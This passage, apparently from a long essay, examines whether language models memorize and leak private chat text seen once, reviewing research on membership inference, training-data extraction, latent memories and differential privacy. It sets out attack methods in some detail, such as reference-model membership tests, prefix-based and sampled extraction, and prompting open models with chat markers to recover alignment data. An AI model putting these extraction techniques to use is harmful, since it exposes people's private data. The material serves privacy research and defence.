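In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a family of models for such comparisons. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text, and each model has a counterpart whose training data also included planted texts. These were passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and exam questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The team first removed matching documents from the web text so that these counts would be accurate.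 The planted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

They then ran four standard membership tests on the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. The usual score for such a test is the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen text that wasn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table gives the best AUC among the four tests.

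| Planted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from less popular books | 0.545 | 0.62 | 0.813 | 0.996 |
| Made-up biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions | 0.58 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 1.0 |

With one copy, the tests do little better than chance. However, none of the four tests uses a comparison model, so they could miss a trace that one copy leaves. Without a comparison model, a test mostly measures how predictable a text is for any model. In the OLMo experiment, tests of this kind also came within 0.07 of chance, while a test that used a comparison model reached 0.767 on the same texts. *Hubble* also reports some evidence that single copies matter. Models trained on 100 billion tokens answered questions from three of the planted test sets more accurately if the question had appeared once in their training data than if it had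 not appeared.

Wei and colleagues found that, with the same number of copies, models memorized planted texts less on nearly every measure when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorized the texts. Copies in the last quarter led to more memorization than copies spread evenly throughout. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones to memorize a text. The researchers advise developers to train on more data and to put sensitive material early in training.

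Neither piece of advice fits chats, because companies tend to use them late in training, when there is much less data to dilute them and much less training left to weaken the trace. The owner's sentence is therefore likely to leave a stronger trace if it appears in a set of a few million chats than if it appears on a web page the model trained on in its first week.

A text can be partly repeated in the training set even if no exact copy of it appears there. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined this later kind of training and found that whether a model memorizes a text depends on how much of the text recurs in the same training set. If hundreds of people paste the same form letter into a chatbot, each letter is partly a repeat even though the names differ. *Hubble* also includes models trained on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies.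 Those models could still supply the personal details, and the 8-billion-weight model trained on many versions of each biography was even better at answering from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. An owner who discusses the March sale in twenty chats has therefore given the company twenty versions of the same secret, even if no sentence appears twice.

### What the person asking already knows

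The planted biographies describe invented people, with details such as birthplace, university, date of birth, email address and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues tried to recover a missing detail under several assumptions about what an attacker already knew. When the prompt contained most of the biography and the attacker only had to choose among possible answers, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right after just 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. The model also retained some details from the same biography better than others.

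This fits the retrieval view well. The bakery's staff know the owner's name, the shop's address and perhaps the estate agent, so they could write a far better prompt than a stranger.

The direction of the question also mattered for the planted chats, as it did for the invented composer Uriah Hawthorne. Each chat had a random username, and what the user said reflected a short description of a person, which the team called a persona. When asked to pick the right persona for a username out of ten, the models did about as well as guessing. When asked to pick the username for a persona, the best model was right 34% of the time on chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

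### Whether one person can find out

The weak membership scores for single copies might only mean that the tests were crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore ran one of the strongest known tests at a scale nobody had tried before. For each model they tested, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a large pool of web texts, so each text was in the training data of about half the reference models. They then compared the tested model's loss on a text with the usual losses of reference models that had trained on it and of those that hadn't, and judged which group it resembled more.

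They trained over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and a billion weights. When models of various sizes made one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The model with about a billion weights scored 0.553. A second pass clearly raised the score. A model with 44 million weights scored 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. Texts from late in training were easier to detect, in line with *Hubble*.

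One person can learn little from such a test, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100,000 bakery owners have used a chatbot, and that the company trained on the chats of 200 of them. Someone tests all 100,000 using the twin-model method from the OLMo experiment, with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people whose chats weren't used. At that threshold the method catches 3.8% of texts that were in the training data, so it will flag about 8 of the 200 owners whose chats the company used and about 998 of the others. An owner who is flagged has less than a 1% chance of being one of the 200. An owner who isn't flagged also learns almost nothing, because the chance falls only from 0.2% to 0.19%.

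A flag is stronger evidence if the company is known to train on many of its chats. If it trained on half of them, 79% of the flagged owners would have chats in the training data, but the test would still miss 96% of the owners whose chats were used.

Some texts are much easier to detect than others. StackExchange posts are short and often formulaic, so they resemble chats more than scientific papers do. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for these posts, they caught 52% of those in the training data at the same false-alarm rate. In the bakery example, a test with that detection rate would catch 104 of the 200 owners, but only about 9% of all the owners it flagged would be among those 200.

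Training on a group of texts is much easier to detect than training on one, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that someone had trained on a collection. A research team like Mestre's, with years of chats, would have far more material, but it would also need a close reference model and comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data. When the researchers compared 13 papers that had never been in the data with StackExchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time. For chats about reverse transcriptases, the comparison texts would have to be unseen chats about very similar biology. Hardly anyone except the company could train the reference model, so the people who could check are the same people who made the promise. This gives the recipient view some practical support.

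A text can also pass a membership test and still be hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. Even the most exposed of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to produce with 90% confidence. The weights therefore held a detectable trace of texts that the model would almost never write out. On the retrieval view, someone who only sends prompts wouldn't get these texts from the model at all.

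### Texts that seem to come back

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) reported in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that a model can stop reproducing a text it saw once and later reproduce it again without further training on it. At many points in training, they gave Pythia-1B and Amber, a 7-billion-weight model, the first 32 tokens of a training text and counted how many edits it would take to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true ones. The models never came close to reproducing most texts, but they got some nearly right thousands of steps after getting them almost entirely wrong.

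The researchers suspected that these texts had been in the weights all along. They took the earlier version of the model, added a small random number to every weight, and checked the output again. They did this 200 times for each text and kept the output closest to the original. This recovered many of the missing texts, but not texts the model never learned or hadn't yet trained on. Generating 200 different continuations with the unaltered model didn't recover the missing texts.

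If the same were true of private remarks, it would be good evidence for the containment view, since the words would be in the weights even when no prompt brought them out. A company that tests only what its chatbot says would miss them. An attacker would have trouble using the method, however, because it requires the weights and because the researchers picked the best of 200 attempts by comparing each with the true text, which an attacker wouldn't have.

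The model may also have trained on these texts more than once. The examples in an earlier version, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), include a Creative Commons licence notice that appears on huge numbers of scientific articles and an automatic message telling Spanish speakers which Ubuntu help channel to use. The researchers searched for repeats only in the part of training they were studying, which began after 10,000 steps, so they didn't count any copies in the roughly 20 billion tokens Pythia had already processed. The later version uses data with duplicates removed, but such cleaning generally looks for duplicate documents and can leave the same notice at the foot of many different ones.

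The comparison with texts that never reappeared makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove this doubt. The researchers selected the reappearing texts because the model later produced them, and a model is more likely to produce a stock notice than a private remark. If the model is already partway through learning a notice from many copies, a small change to the weights may well be enough for it to complete the notice.

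Huang and colleagues examined texts that seemed rare but that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could still recite. Just over half were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and a fifth were slight variants of other texts. The rest followed a pattern such as counting, or combined common phrases. The researchers called this sort of memorization from a single exposure an illusion. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges more research on how models change during training, agrees but adds that very basic gaps remain in what is known about memorization.

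When Huang and colleagues inserted truly new texts once, the same model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row. That is nearly as long as the bakery sentence, but it was the peak shortly after exposure, with only 128 texts in a batch, and it includes tokens the model could have guessed. The passages were shorter with larger batches. When the researchers shuffled a text's tokens, which made it more like a random code, the models reproduced about 5. The researchers judged it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights could memorize an arbitrary text word for word after one exposure, given Pythia's normal batches of 1,024.

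More recent work is consistent with the broader idea of hidden traces. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on an artificial grammar. Further training on restricted data quickly stopped them from producing sequences that used certain rules, but their internal representation of those rules faded slowly. The models had learned these rules from many examples, though, not from a single remark. Eichin and colleagues' finding that later training hardly disturbs some rare texts also suggests that traces can persist. Both findings are compatible with the fading in the OLMo experiment, which is an average over thousands of texts, so traces of a few texts could persist.

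These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and commercial chatbots may run on models a hundred times larger. *Hubble*'s results don't allow a simple extrapolation to that size, because larger models memorize a text from fewer copies but usually train on far more data, which makes them less likely to memorize any one text.

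## Whether anyone can get a once-seen text out

Researchers who try to get training text out of models report success rates from less than 1% to more than 70%. Most of the difference comes from which texts they tried and how much of each text they already had.

### From GPT-2 to deployed chatbots

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. Without looking for any particular text, they generated 600,000 samples from the model and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as GPT-2 assigning a sample a much higher probability than a smaller version of the model did. They checked 1,800 of the high-ranking samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. The extracted text included one person's name, address and phone number, and the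 usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

A text that appears in only one document can still go through training many times, so this is less like the bakery owner's situation than it sounds. The paper lists nine random strings that GPT-2 reproduced, each from a single document. Each string occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the training data about 12 times over, so even the rarest string had gone through training about 120 times.

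Carlini and colleagues also tried to recover web addresses from a document that repeated some of them often. The largest GPT-2 model produced every address that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the tested addresses that occurred 8 or 17 times. The model was trained on the data 12 times over, so it had trained on each address that occurred 17 times about 200 times.

Companies train chatbots to answer people instead of continuing their text, which makes memorized passages harder to extract but doesn't remove them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT stop acting as an assistant and print training text. They confirmed that the text was training data by matching it against a huge collection of web text, so they couldn't have confirmed a remark from a private chat. In 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and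 colleagues extracted books from commercial models, but well-known books have many copies online, so this doesn't show that text seen only once can be extracted.

### The attacker who already has half the text

An attack like the one on GPT-2 finds only the memorized text that the model happens to produce. That attack found about 600 examples in 40 gigabytes of training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports much more memorization in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which memorized at least 1% of its training data. The researchers measured this by prompting the model with passages from that data.

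Researchers usually test this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a training document and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. (Some use shorter passages. Eichin and colleagues use 32 tokens for each half.) Whoever runs the test must already have half of the passage, word for word. That is realistic for a novel or a news article, but usually only the user and the company have the opening words of a private chat. The bakery sentence is only about 14 tokens long, so an attacker would need the 50 tokens that came before it in the chat. A low success rate on this test is good news for the owner, but a high one doesn't show that anyone could use the attack.

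The test can also miss text that the model would give up on a second or third attempt. Researchers usually have the software choose the most probable token at every step, which always produces the same answer. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage for which a Pythia model's first choice was right for 36 tokens in a row. The next correct token was only its second choice, so the answer went wrong from there. When the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same model writes the whole ending correctly 16.2% of the time. The number of attempts an attacker needs is

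attempts = log(1 − desired chance of success) ÷ log(1 − chance per attempt).

An attacker needs log(0.05) ÷ log(0.838), or about 17, attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this ending at least once. The attacker then has to recognise the right answer among the 17. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often possible for phone and credit card numbers, because the attacker can check them elsewhere.

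### Memory or prediction

A correct ending doesn't by itself show that the model learned it from the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) showed this with a deliberately silly experiment in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it repeated 70.1% of them correctly. It also repeated 70.6% of passages written after its training ended. Someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken this repetition for a very high rate of extraction.

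More serious methods can lead to the same mistake. Other researchers had used software to search for short prompts that make a model produce a given quotation, and had treated success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they also found one for something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

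Their remedy is to use matched controls, which are comparable texts known not to be in the training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ends. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of every passage and recorded how probable it made the real ending. For each training passage they then calculated

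p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1).

If four of the 5,000 controls score at least as high as a passage, p is 5 ÷ 5,001, or 0.1%. The researchers choose in advance how often they are willing to call a text memorized when it wasn't in the training data, and they call a passage memorized only if p is no higher than that rate. A passage that fails this test may still be memorized, because a different prompt might have led the model to produce it.

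They first counted how often the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, gave a passage's exact ending when it always chose the most probable token. For endings of 10 tokens, it succeeded with 7.54% of the training passages. The controls set a floor of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For endings of 50 tokens, it succeeded with 0.74%, and the floor was 0.04%. That floor came from a single control, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

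The bakery sentence is closer to the 10-token case, so a correct completion would be weak evidence that the company had trained on the owner's chat. The alarm code is even shorter, but a correct completion would be much better evidence, because the other 999,999 possible codes serve as controls.

Removing a text from the training data doesn't always stop a model from completing it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 passages, many of them from software licences, that a one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 could complete word for word. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete a significant share of the passages. Licences exist in many slightly different versions, so the model had probably trained on close copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a text as absent from the training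 data only if there are no near-copies either.

### Two-thirds of a novel, or an eighth

Matched controls also work for a single book. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. As a control they used the novel that Brown published in 2025. They moved through each book in overlapping steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer book. (They first removed passages in which a control book quoted older works. The control for *The Hunger Games* quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".)

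By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But the thresholds for the books they tested were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A person who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need

log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

At a thousand attempts per second, this would take about 95 billion years. The researchers treat 100,000 attempts as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a person could get only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens per passage may differ. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with controls and can be extracted within a realistic number of attempts.

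Probabilities this small can still be evidence of memorization because 50 tokens of ordinary prose are hard to guess. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for the whole ending is equivalent to about 38% per token. An ending needs a probability of about 81% per token to come out within 100,000 attempts.

This gap is a problem for the containment view, that a model contains whatever someone can make it reproduce. With unlimited attempts, a model that picks from its whole vocabulary would eventually write any text, including the 2025 novel it never trained on. A defender of the view can limit the number of attempts, but doing so accepts the main idea of the retrieval view. Cooper and Grimmelmann's legal definition requires that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy, so it would cover the passages someone could feasibly extract and probably not the others.

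The patterns view better fits the 56% of the novel that the model has memorized but nobody could extract. Training has pushed the model towards Brown's wording in those passages. But these patterns are specific to this book, since the model assigns much lower probabilities to another of Brown's thrillers. So the patterns view is wrong if it means that a model holds only general knowledge of how people write.

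On the retrieval view, a person with 100,000 attempts can get about an eighth of the novel from the model, and a person with ten attempts gets less. On the recipient view, a company that publishes the weights gives the public about an eighth of the novel as readable text. For most of the rest, it gives people little more than a way to check passages they already have.

The gap can be much smaller for a short secret inside a longer text. Suppose the owner's instructions for locking up are 50 tokens long and have an overall probability of 10⁻²¹, and the alarm code takes up three of those tokens. Someone who already has the text before the code needs the model to produce only those three. If each had the average probability of 38%, the code would come out about once in every 18 attempts. The tokens of a random code would probably be less likely than average, but it may still be possible to extract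 the part that matters from a passage that nobody could extract as a whole.

The 12.3% figure is not an estimate for private chats, because *The Da Vinci Code* is one of the best-selling novels of this century and people quote it all over the web. Cooper and colleagues also tested *Killer Instinct*, a less famous thriller by Joseph Finder. It was in the training data too, but only one passage passed the threshold. The owner's chat, which has no copies or quotations anywhere, is more like *Killer Instinct* than *The Da Vinci Code*.

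### Passages that occur only once

A December 2025 study by Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, seems to contradict this. The researchers used 1,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occur only once in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They gave several open models the first 50 tokens of each passage, had each model write 20 continuations, and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. GPT-J reproduced the exact ending for 70.6% of the passages. A much smaller model from the same developers, with 125 million weights, did so for 19.8%.

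The passages came from a public contest in extracting training data, whose organisers had picked examples that were fairly easy to extract. They also counted only exact repeats of the full 100 tokens, so a passage with many near-copies could still count as occurring once. Huang and colleagues had found that templates and slight variants explain most such cases in the Pile. Comparing the studies shows that the results depend heavily on which passages are chosen.

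| Passages | Model | How researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occur once in the Pile | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Fairly easy to extract | 70.6% of endings exact |
| Occur once in the Pile | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Fairly easy to extract | 62.5% of endings exact |
| Wikipedia entries | OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | At random | 0.74% of endings exact |
| New web text, inserted once | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Checked against the Pile for overlap | About 12 tokens in a row at most |

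Pythia models of the same size completed 50 tokens of most contest passages, but only about a dozen tokens of truly new text after one exposure. The contest passages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the bakery sentence.

Al Sahili and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to private chats. They further trained two small models on emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public after its collapse. The roughly 16,500 emails included 1,000 that contained a phone number and appeared once in the training set. Given the text before the number, one model produced the right number for 33.5% of these emails and the other for 44.8%, each on a single attempt. For emails that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

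These rates are high, but training made three passes through the dataset, so the models trained on each "single" email three times. An employee's number may also appear in the signatures of other emails. And because the Enron emails have been public for two decades, the models may have trained on some of them before the experiment. A matched control, such as an invented number in each email, would have shown how much these other sources contributed.

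The experiment also used batches of only four emails, so each email had an unusually large influence on the weights. A small firm that trains a model on its own customer messages may well work under similar conditions, but a large lab that trains once on millions of chats doesn't. The owner therefore has more to fear from the alarm company's homemade support bot than from a large lab's chatbot.

### Small differences and surrounding text

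A test that requires an exact match counts a missing comma as a failure. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also count close copies. Adding up the probabilities of every close copy is impractical, since a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens replaced. Their software instead follows the 20 most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end within five token changes of the original. The total never exceeds the true probability, and computing it takes about as much work as generating 20 samples.

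Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages tested on the largest OLMo 2 model, 0.61% were extractable when the model's one fixed answer had to match the passage exactly. The figure rose to 2.57% when the test allowed small differences and counted any passage the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing. The rate stayed near zero for passages dating from after the model's training. In *The Great Gatsby*, the looser test found 1,606 passages that Llama 2 70B could produce only with small differences, often in the spacing around a dash.

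Whether close copies matter depends on the secret. A close copy such as "I'm selling the bakery in March and the staff do not know" would harm the owner as much as the exact words. An alarm code with one wrong digit is useless at a keypad that locks after three tries, but it would help a burglar who has unlimited tries.

The text around a prompt also matters. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 random passages from a collection of web pages. They measured how probable three open chatbot models made the next 32 tokens when the prompt also included a related document, an unrelated one or neither. Their threshold was generous, since a passage could pass even if an attacker might need millions of attempts to extract it. With Llama 3 8B, 318 passages (0.6%) passed in at least one of these conditions when the prompt contained 32 tokens of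 the original, and 858 (1.7%) did when it contained 128.

Passages well above the threshold stayed there whatever document the researchers put before them, while those near it often crossed it. Adding a document pushed passages below the threshold more often than above it, but the model produced some passages only when a document was added. A company that tests its model with prompts alone would miss these passages.

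Satvaty and colleagues also found much less memorization when they formatted the prompt as a chat. In that format the model generates a reply to the passage, whereas in training it learned to continue the passage. This gives users of an ordinary chatbot some protection, but someone who has the weights can leave out the chat format.

### Text from the last stages of training

Attacks that start from a passage's opening require the attacker to have some of the text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted training examples without having any of their text. They targeted the material that developers use late in training to teach a model to follow instructions, solve maths problems and behave safely. Companies are also most likely to use conversations at this stage.

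During this training, a special marker shows where a user's message begins. The researchers gave an open model, the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, nothing except that marker, and the model wrote a message of its own. They did this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 published examples from one stage of the model's training. Many were almost identical to real examples. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice maths question with the same problem and correct answer as a real example, but mostly different wrong answers.

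The two versions of this question were only 70% alike on a standard measure of matching characters, which is too low to count as memorized. Barbero and colleagues therefore used software that compares texts by meaning, which scored the two versions at 0.986 out of 1. They estimate that matching characters would have missed at least nine in ten of the examples they found.

Matched controls matter even more when a match is judged by meaning than when it is judged by wording. If a model invented a message from a bakery owner who hadn't told the staff about a sale, the message would score high against the real owner's chat, but also against any similar chat the model hadn't been trained on. Many maths problems in such collections also resemble one another, so near-copies are a problem here too. The experiment therefore shows that a stranger can recover a good deal of a collection, but it doesn't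 measure how likely any one unusual message is to be recovered.

The method also depends on controlling the markers, which users of a closed chatbot normally can't do, so it doesn't directly work on the commercial models most people talk to. If a company published the weights of a model trained on chats, anyone could try the method.

### Who might try

A stranger who knows nothing about the bakery has the hardest task. The model would have to generate the sale or the code unprompted, and the stranger would have to pick it out from the many bakeries and codes the model invents. The attack on GPT-2 shows that strangers can find text the model was trained on a hundred times, but no experiment described here shows a stranger recovering an ordinary private remark the model was trained on once.

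The owner's staff, competitors and relatives can write much better prompts, like the attackers in *Hubble* who already knew most of a biography. Carlini and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2 continued π correctly up to the 25th digit when given only the first few digits, but got 799 right when the prompt also named the number. Employees also have less to find out and can check a suspicion against what they see at work.

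Most people trying to extract a secret still don't have the exact words that came before it in the chat, and the highest success rates depend on having those words. The exception is text that the secret's owner pasted from elsewhere. If the owner pasted in an email they had sent to an estate agent, the agent also has the words that came before the secret in that email.

Someone who has the weights can try to extract the text as often as their computers allow, without filters, usage limits or a company watching for suspicious prompts. They can also rank every possible alarm code by how likely the model is to produce it and, if they have a version of the model from before it trained on the chats, see which codes have risen. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) found that changing a prompt slightly, or using a smaller model or an earlier version, yields different pieces of training text, so an attacker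 who combines these methods can extract more than any single test would suggest.

SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports extracting more than half of the training set from models further trained on a small collection. The researchers first developed attacks that use the weights, then adapted them to need only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. A company that keeps its weights secret but shows customers these scores may therefore lose some of the protection that secrecy provides.

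The greatest risk to the owner would come from an employee who has the weights or can hire somebody to use them. Even this employee could recover the text only if the single exposure had left a strong enough trace, and the average gain for a text as long as the bakery sentence is only about 36%.

### The words and the idea

All these attacks look for a text or a close match to it. Someone who confides a plan or a discovery usually cares more about whether the model has learned what the text says.

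*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, distinguishes memorized text from memorized facts. It notes that a model that has memorized a sentence word for word has also memorized the fact in it, at least in a crude form. The model may still be unable to use that fact, as with the invented composer Uriah Hawthorne. *FictionalQA* (2025) also reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that states it.

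Huang and colleagues concluded that a model rebuilds a memorized passage partly from its general knowledge of language, rather than storing it simply as a string of words. They had Pythia models recite memorized passages and, during the recitation, replaced parts of the model's internal representation of the prompt with values from unrelated text. Some of the recited tokens changed, so they depended on the replaced parts. Others stayed the same, because the model could work them out from the words it had just written. This kind of rebuilding fits the patterns view's account of how a model works, although the passage still comes out word for word.

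*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) distinguishes three abilities a model may gain from a passage about an invented person or place: completing the original sentence, completing a paraphrase of it, and combining several sentences to reach a conclusion that none states. The researchers inserted such passages during training and tracked the probability of the right answer at each step. That probability rose over several steps after the model had trained on a passage, much as Huang and colleagues observed for exact wording.

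A researcher's unpublished finding, like the one Mestre worried about, would do the most harm in the third form, if a model combined it with what it had already learned. Barbero and colleagues came closest to testing whether something useful can leak without its exact wording. They trained a new model on extracted examples, most of which weren't exact copies, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's abilities. But this took hundreds of thousands of examples rather than one remark.

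There is very little evidence about ideas that someone mentions once. Experiments on facts mostly use simple statements about invented people and places, because researchers can check the answers and be sure that the model hasn't trained on them before. But other people, or a model, may reach a real scientific idea from public data. To test whether a model got the idea from the person who mentioned it, researchers would need controls: other true findings that are just as hard to reach and that nobody had told the model about.

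A proper test would also need many attempts. Suppose a model that never trained on the biologist's chat looks first in the right part of a DNA database in 1% of its searches. If training on the chat raised that rate by 36%, the average gain for the bakery sentence, it would become 1.36%. Researchers would need to run about 14,000 searches with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

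## What differential privacy can guarantee to one user

Attacks on trained models keep improving, and researchers can only test the ones already known. A company that trains a model with differential privacy limits in advance how much any one piece of data can change it. The company can prove this limit without knowing which data is sensitive or what attacks people will invent.

### The definition

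Training involves chance, because the software picks its starting weights and its batches at random. The same training data can therefore lead to many different models, some more likely than others. Imagine two training sets that are identical except that only one includes the bakery owner's chat. Differential privacy requires that, for every set S of possible models,

P(the model trained with the chat is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model trained without it is in S) + δ,

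and that the same holds with the two training sets swapped. S could be all the models that print 704918 when someone asks for the alarm code, or all those that search a certain part of a DNA database first. The limit applies to every such set, including sets that nobody has thought of checking.

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the chat makes no difference to the model and the company gains nothing by training on it. The factor is about 7.4 when ε is 2 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

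Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Suppose a company published each chat in full with a one in a thousand chance and otherwise ignored it. With a million chats, it would expose about a thousand, yet it would still satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.001. Developers therefore usually choose a delta far below one divided by the number of people in the data, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

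### Clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step in two places. It first computes a separate gradient for each text in the batch and measures each gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, DP-SGD shrinks the gradient to length C. Without this clipping, a surprising text such as a random code could change the weights much more than an ordinary one.

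The software then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total before it updates the weights. No single text can change the total by more than C, so noise of about that size makes it much harder to tell whether the text was included. The model can still learn patterns that many texts share, because their gradients add up.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, in this way. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C. If every sequence in a batch pushed the weights in the same direction, their total could be over 800,000 times the noise, while one sequence could reach only 1.6 times the noise. One sequence would still have too much influence if it were used at every step, but the software picked each batch at random, so any given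 sequence took part in only a few of the 100,000 steps, and nobody looking at the finished model knows which ones.

### What the limit comes to in numbers

Leaving out the tiny delta, suppose that a test for whether a chat was in the training data wrongly flags a share a of the chats that weren't. It can then correctly flag at most

the smaller of e^ε × a and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − a)

of those that were. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a matching limit for extraction, where a is the chance of guessing the secret without the model's help. The table applies both to the bakery, assuming that all million codes and all twelve months are equally likely.

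| Epsilon | Most members a test can catch with 0.1% false alarms | Highest chance of getting the alarm code in one guess | Highest chance of getting the month of the sale in one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 in a million | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4 in a million | 62% |
| 5 | 15% | 148 in a million | 99.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 2.2% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

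An epsilon of 8 barely restricts a membership test, but it limits a burglar's chance of guessing the code to 0.3%, or 0.9% with three tries at the keypad, because the code is hard to guess without the model. Training can contribute at most about 1.44 × ε bits towards guessing a secret, so at epsilon 8 it contributes no more than 11.5 of the code's 20 bits. A month has only 3.6 bits, so even an epsilon of 2 gives the owner little assurance that "March" will stay secret.

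These are upper limits, and ordinary training often stays below them. In the Stockholm team's experiment with OLMo 2, one exposure made a text as long as the bakery sentence about 36% more probable on average, whereas epsilon 2 would allow an increase of more than 600%. The team's membership test identified 3.8% of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where epsilon 2 would allow 7.4%. But when the team set a separate threshold for StackExchange posts, the test identified 52% of them, more than any training method with an epsilon of 2 for each post would allow. A low average doesn't protect a user whose chat is unusually exposed, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every chat.

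### A limit that later attacks can't raise

Nothing an attacker does with the trained model can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original chats. The guarantee still holds if they prompt the model a million times, rank every possible code or train it further on other data. Researchers call this property post-processing.

This helps with the retrieval view's most awkward problem, that a model might come to possess an alarm code because somebody published a better way to prompt it. With a low enough epsilon, the company doesn't have to date its claim or list the attacks it has tried, because it has limited the trace itself. A defender of the containment view also gets a reason, which no test can supply, to think that even the best possible attack would fail. The limit still holds if the company sells or loses the weights, when its own promises may no longer protect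 the code's owner.

The guarantee doesn't cancel out what an attacker already knows. Someone who has the first five digits of the code has a one in ten chance of guessing the last digit, and an epsilon of 2 would allow a model to raise that chance to 74%. The guarantee also doesn't cover the company's logs.

Epsilon also adds up when the company trains on the same chat again. If it trains three successive models on the chat, each with an epsilon of 2, the combined epsilon for a person with access to all three is up to 6. That person's highest possible chance of getting the code rises from 7.4 in a million to about 400 in a million.

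### One sequence, one phone or one person

So far the guarantee has covered one chat. The privacy unit is whatever the guarantee covers, and an epsilon means very little until the company has named that unit.

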